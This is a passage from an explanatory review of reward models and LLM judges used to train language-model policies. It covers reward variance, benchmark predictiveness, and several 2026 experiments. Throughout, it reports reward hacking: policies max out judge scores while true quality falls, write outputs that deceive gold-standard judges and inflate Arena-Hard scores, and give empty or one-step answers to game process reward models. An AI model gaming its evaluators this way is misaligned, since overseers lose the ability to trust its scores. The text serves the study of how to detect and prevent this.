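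| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold scores with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The perfectly accurate model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models did. Over roughly the first two passes through the data, one of the classifiers even raised it more than the gold model itself, which had a reward variance of only 0.256. After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them deliberately extreme.

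The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training continued. With a less accurate model, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also reached a given gold score with less KL divergence from the original policy. In best-of-n selection, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

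Reward variance explains only part of the result in *RRC*. When all the answers beat the reference, or all lose to it, verdict probabilities have almost no variance, as in the theory. But in the earlier example with rewards of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, the variance is 0.18, higher than the 0.14 of evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1. Three answers of different quality earn the same reward in that example, and variance does not measure this problem.

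The theory also applies differently to GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments with RLOO, a related algorithm that doesn't. Under GRPO, shrinking all the gaps by the same factor would leave the advantages unchanged, so small gaps should matter less than ties and noise.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

The same reward model can also separate one policy's answers well and another's badly. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but the gold score did not rise accordingly because the model was inaccurate.

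Malik and colleagues found a similar dependence on the policy when they tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts a reward model's usefulness. They first had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

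They then trained policies with PPO, using 17 classifiers they had built. The starting policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows four of the classifiers.

| Classifier built from | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, poor labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
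| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very bad classifier made the policy worse, but above a benchmark score of about 50, a better classifier score made almost no difference to the policy. The nine reasonably good classifiers built from Tulu models all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The classifier with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet it improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

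That classifier came from a Llama model that shares Tulu's base model but was fine-tuned differently. A smaller drop occurred when the classifier's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy, and they advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. Their results fit Razin and colleagues' theory, but Malik and colleagues did not test whether low reward variance caused the drop.

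Other benchmarks showed the same pattern in these experiments. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, reports that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

Malik and colleagues trained policies only with classifiers, so their results do not show whether generative judges depend on the policy's origin in the same way. The results do show that a lead of a few points on a benchmark is weak evidence for choosing one reward model over another to train a policy.

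### Reasoning only when unsure

Ranking answers by pairwise comparison multiplies the computation a reasoning judge needs. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation per comparison by training one model to judge in two modes. In the fast mode, the model reads both answers and immediately outputs A or B, which takes about as much computation as a classifier. In the slow mode, it reasons before giving its verdict.

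The researchers started from Qwen3 models and used 20,000 pairs from RM-R1's training data. They first trained the fast mode, which gives an immediate verdict, with a Bradley-Terry loss on the probabilities of A and B. They then added the word "tie" to the prompt as a signal to reason, and trained the slow mode with GRPO. Training the fast mode first also improved the slow mode's reasoning. In slow mode, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.2 on RM-Bench with the first stage and 83.4 without it.

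The model starts every comparison in the fast mode and goes on to reason only if two measures of confidence are both below their thresholds. One is the difference between the probabilities of A and B, and the other is higher when less probability goes to other tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version and of a Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier built from the same base model.

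| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 | 0.1 |
| Slow mode only | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 | 26.1 |
| Fast, then slow if unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 | – |

The combined model is as accurate as full reasoning but uses 22.5% fewer tokens and takes 27.1% less time. It saves the most time on easy comparisons, cutting time by 44.0% on RewardBench but only 9.5% on JudgeBench. The model skipped reasoning on 38.9% of all pairs and was wrong on about 4% of those.

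The combined model's average is 1.1 points higher than the classifier's, entirely because of RM-Bench. The classifier had far more training data, but it also takes much less computation to run. Many developers would not accept 19 seconds per comparison for such a small gain in accuracy. At that speed, ranking eight answers would require 28 comparisons and take about nine minutes on one graphics processor if it handled them one at a time, although processing them in batches would be much faster.

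Wu and colleagues see room to improve accuracy by choosing better between the modes. On JudgeBench, the fast mode was right and the slow mode wrong on 18.1% of pairs, and choosing the better mode for each pair would give an accuracy of 90.3%. Two judges with the same accuracies and unrelated errors would have the same ceiling, so it is less impressive than it looks. Reaching it would also require knowing which verdict was correct.

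The researchers did not train a policy with this model. Doing so would require converting its verdicts into rewards, since it compares answers in pairs. Its probabilities are probably less extreme when it judges quickly than when it reasons first, so using them as rewards could give two equally good answers different rewards just because the model reasoned about only one of them. Basing each answer's reward on the number of comparisons it wins would avoid this problem.

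## The Meta and Yale experiment: training policies against reasoning and non-reasoning judges

Several of the earlier policy experiments with generative judges could have missed reward hacking that starts late. In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale published a longer experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained policies for up to 1,200 steps against reasoning and non-reasoning judges, and scored the policies' answers throughout with a stronger judge.

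### The design

As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a large model replaces human annotators. The gold-standard judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because they could read its reasoning and train other judges on it. In its instructions, they warned it about answers written to manipulate the judge, because policies in a preliminary experiment had tended to write them.

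The researchers used about 164,000 training examples labelled by gpt-oss-120b to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges were trained with supervised learning to output the score immediately. The reasoning judges were first distilled to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning and scores, then trained with GRPO. Because reasoning judges take more compute to train and run, the largest reasoning judge had 8 billion parameters.

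In the GRPO stage, a judge earned

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81,

or −1 if its output was malformed. A judge that is one point off earns 0.99, and one that is three points off earns 0.89. This stage did less than its place in the recipe suggests. After distillation, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself without stopping. Reinforcement learning reduced this to less than 1%, and the researchers attribute most of the stage's benefit to better formatting.

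The non-reasoning judges resemble classifiers, but they keep the language model's original output layer instead of a Bradley-Terry one, and they were trained on absolute scores rather than pairs. The results therefore apply to ordinary classifiers only by analogy.

The three policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers trained them with GRPO on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not seen, with eight answers to each prompt. To get a finer reward than a whole number, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to 8, the reward is 7.4. They then tested the policies on 1,000 other prompts with both the training judge and the gold-standard judge.

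### What happened to the policies

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained with, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

Two attempts to prevent reward hacking also failed. The researchers trained the Llama policy against the largest non-reasoning judge with four strengths of KL penalty, and the policy hacked the reward at every strength. They also had the gold-standard judge write a rubric for each request, and gave these rubrics to the non-reasoning judge during both its training and the policy's. The rubrics made the judge more accurate, but the policies still exploited it.

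Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges had gold scores that kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, gold scores eventually declined, but they peaked higher and fell less severely than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

The table compares these outcomes with each judge's accuracy on fixed answers. Accuracy is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The table shows alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement with the gold-standard judge.

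| Judge | Parameters | Agreement | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | 14B | 87.8 | fell |
| Non-reasoning, with rubrics | 14B | 89.7 | fell |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 4B | 85.1 | fell |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 8B | 86.0 | fell |
| Reasoning, distillation then reinforcement learning | 4B | 85.9 | kept rising |
| Reasoning, distillation then reinforcement learning | 8B | 89.3 | kept rising |

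A judge's agreement on fixed answers did not predict whether training against it led to reward hacking. The non-reasoning judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table but led to reward hacking, while the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge had one of the lowest and did not appear to lead to it.

### Distillation or reinforcement learning

The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone also wrote out their reasoning, since Qwen3 models can already reason. They were trained with the same reward as the other reasoning judges but never saw the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Policies exploited them much as they exploited the non-reasoning judges. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with the gold-standard judge about as well as the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge did, so differing accuracy does not explain the opposite results.

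Neither written reasoning nor reinforcement learning on verdicts was therefore enough to keep the gold score rising. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used as a reasoning judge without further training also brought only small gains. Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge needs access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning, and suggest that detailed supervision of the reasoning can matter more than supervision of the final score. They did not train a policy with a judge trained only by distillation, which would have shown whether the reinforcement learning stage did more than tidy the judge's output.

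The result raises doubts about judges such as J1, which was trained by reinforcement learning without distillation. It is also hard to apply when the labels come from people, because there is usually no record of their reasoning to imitate. Datasets with written reasons, like the one both Alibaba groups used, are an exception.

### Reasoning length and pairwise judging

The gold-standard judge can reason at low, medium or high effort, and the main experiments used high effort. Liu and colleagues also distilled 8-billion-parameter judges from the gold-standard judge's shorter reasoning.

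| Effort | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge learned to satisfy it sooner than those trained with the medium-effort judge, and their reward hacking was worse. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average neither judge's policies matched the high-effort judge's under the gold standard. The low-effort judge may have been weaker partly because it had less training data, about 125,000 examples. The researchers had kept only examples on which shorter reasoning led to the same score as high effort.

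The researchers ran a smaller experiment with 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges and the Llama policy. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on 90.0% of pairs, and the reasoning judge agreed with it on 94.8%. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers that it beat, much like the win counts in *RRC*. As before, the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge learned to hack its reward, while the gold scores of the policy trained with the reasoning judge rose.

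### The cost of a reasoning judge

A reasoning judge can use at least as much computation as the policy it helps to train, because it writes a full judgment of every answer. In the main experiment, the policy was trained on 32 A100 graphics processors and the reasoning judge ran on another 32. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours in total. A non-reasoning judge outputs only one digit per answer, so most of the reasoning judge's computation goes to reasoning.

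Training the judge took less computation. One pass of supervised training took about 80 GPU-hours, and the reasoning judges needed two or three passes. GRPO took about 640 GPU-hours per 100 steps, and the best judges came after 100 to 200 steps. GRPO, which mostly fixed formatting, therefore used several times as much computation as the supervised distillation, which had the decisive effect on the policies.

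Policy training took about six times as long with pairwise judging on the same hardware, because the judge compared every pair of answers. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take about a month. The researchers said this was why they did not run larger pairwise experiments.

### How the policies earned their high scores

The policies trained with reasoning judges reached their high gold scores by learning to write outputs that deceived the gold-standard judge. Such outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues used as the judge for Arena-Hard. They inspected about 100 outputs from the Llama policy by hand and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to guard against this strategy, without success.

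The table shows how misleading the benchmark became. It lists style-adjusted scores on the second version of Arena-Hard for the two Llama policies and three much stronger models.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 8B, trained with the pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
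| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2 | 27.4 |

Without the style adjustment, the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 99.2 and 97.2, above every other model in the comparison. The deception worked even though Arena-Hard uses different prompts and a different judge from the training runs, and compares answers in pairs, whereas the pointwise judge had scored them one at a time. It worked less well for the policies trained from the two Qwen models, which scored lower on the benchmark.

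Many of the policy results in earlier sections were also scored by a language model, often on Arena-Hard itself. The two Alibaba groups trained their policies for only 90 to 100 steps, while the steep rise in this experiment came after at least 700. Steps in different experiments are not equivalent, but a short run gives a policy less opportunity to learn this kind of deception, so a high score after a long run is harder to trust unless someone has read the answers.

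### When the standard can be fooled

Gao and colleagues treated their gold model's scores as the truth. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges succeeded by that standard, since the policies trained with them scored highly with the gold-standard judge, but a developer who wants useful answers would consider those policies failures.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, interprets the result to mean that training against reasoning judges shifts the hacking to the gold-standard judge. A likely explanation is that a judge that imitates another's reasoning also picks up its blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool the imitator can also fool the original. The non-reasoning judges and those trained by reinforcement learning alone had weaknesses that the gold-standard judge did not share, so it gave lower scores to policies that exploited them.

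Shared weaknesses also defeat a common test for reward hacking. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the warning sign is a growing gap between the scores of the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge cannot cause the gap to grow or hide its growth. But suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus an error:

gap = (quality + training judge's error) − (quality + gold judge's error) = training judge's error − gold judge's error.

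If true quality falls by two points while both judges' errors rise by five, both scores rise by three and the gap between them does not change. The test can detect only errors the two judges do not share.

Using several judges from different companies reduces this risk. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check policies that Scale AI had trained on medical and science questions. This time gpt-oss-120b was a training judge, which checked each answer against a list of criteria. Other runs used a weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini.

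The researchers measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. A stronger judge therefore reduced this kind of hacking but did not eliminate it.

When the panel used the criteria, it preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the criteria it preferred the original on 78.4%. Training made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so the policy gained little by leaving anything out. A judge that applies its criteria correctly can still reward worse answers if the criteria are incomplete.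 Mahmoud and colleagues do not treat the panel as ground truth, since its members may share weaknesses with the training judges.

### An apparent contradiction

Raychev and colleagues found that non-reasoning judges usually trained better policies than reasoning judges. Their gold-standard judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on votes for stories on Reddit. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its preferences, using supervised training for the non-reasoning judges and GRPO for the reasoning judges. They then trained policies by online DPO, in which the policy repeatedly writes two new stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy learns from the choice.

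The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak rating under the gold-standard judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% on the usual scale. In five of the eight comparisons, the lead was larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60.

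A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge became more accurate with more GRPO training, going from 79.2% of pairs judged correctly after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300. However, the policy trained with the 250-step judge was better than the one trained with the 300-step judge.

These results fit the Meta and Yale experiment better than they first appear to. The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning without imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning, because the Reddit-trained gold-standard judge gives its verdict immediately and has no reasoning to imitate. Liu and colleagues also found that policies exploit judges trained this way. In both experiments, the policies with the highest gold scores were trained against the judges that worked most like the gold-standard judge. This similarity may have mattered more than whether a judge reasons.

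Raychev and colleagues also raise the possibility that the gold-standard judge and the non-reasoning judges may share preferences inherited from their original models, but they cannot test this with their data. A different Qwen3 model compared the best outputs from two of the settings and chose those of the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge in 42 of 80 cases, too few to show an advantage. In one setting, 94% of that policy's best-rated outputs began with the same line, so the policy could get high gold scores without varying its writing.

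### Checking against known answers

Maths problems with known solutions make it possible to check a policy's answers regardless of how persuasively they are written. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school maths problems. The judges saw each problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning.

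None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, averaged over repeated runs. But in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded acceptance rates, the judges accepted more answers by the end of training. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When the reward was based on known answers instead of a judge, the accuracy of the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller policy did not clearly improve even with that reward, so the judges alone do not explain its lack of progress.

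Larger judges from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers. Late in the smaller policy's training, a Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of wrong answers, one with 3 billion accepted 86%, and one with 7 billion accepted 47%. This agrees with the Meta and Yale results for non-reasoning judges. Nobody has yet repeated Wang's test with the distilled reasoning judges. Doing so would show whether they reward correct answers or only convincing ones.

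### Process reward models

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning without human labels to train a process reward model for maths, which scores each step of a solution. The model writes no reasoning, so the experiment can help separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of written reasoning.

Their method uses a language model's own sense of whether a step is correct. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct reads a solution in which a plus sign follows each step marked correct and a minus sign follows the first step marked wrong. If j is the proposed position of the first error, the score is

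ln P(minus after step j) + sum over earlier steps t of ln P(plus after step t).

A high score means that the proposed position is plausible according to the language model. The model processes about 13 solutions in a row, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. The researchers built the process reward model from the same language model and trained it by reinforcement learning to predict positions with high scores. For comparison, they trained a supervised version on the same solutions, using human labels of the steps.

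The two versions were about equally good at picking the best of eight solutions, with average accuracies of 60.1% and 60.0%. But when the researchers used them to train policies based on Qwen2.5-7B, the policies began to hack the supervised model at about step 30 and the unsupervised model at about step 100. The policy trained against the supervised model ended up writing empty or nearly empty answers, while the one trained against the unsupervised model wrote a single correct step and stopped.

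Two policies specialised in maths completed all 532 training steps with the unsupervised model and showed no signs of reward hacking, but both hacked the supervised model. The smaller policy averaged 47.3% on three maths tests after training with the unsupervised model, compared with 43.2% after training on whether its final answers were correct. The tests are scored against known answers, so the gain cannot come from fooling a judge.

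Gadetsky and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning explained the difference. They labeled the training solutions with the unsupervised model, then trained a third model on those labels with ordinary supervised training. A policy trained with this third model no longer collapsed into empty answers, but it still hacked the reward by writing the whole solution as one long step. They conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the labels a reward model learns from, and less on whether it learns by reinforcement or supervised training. They ran this test with only one policy, Qwen2.5-7B, and it doesn't show whether supervised training on the new labels also delayed the hacking.
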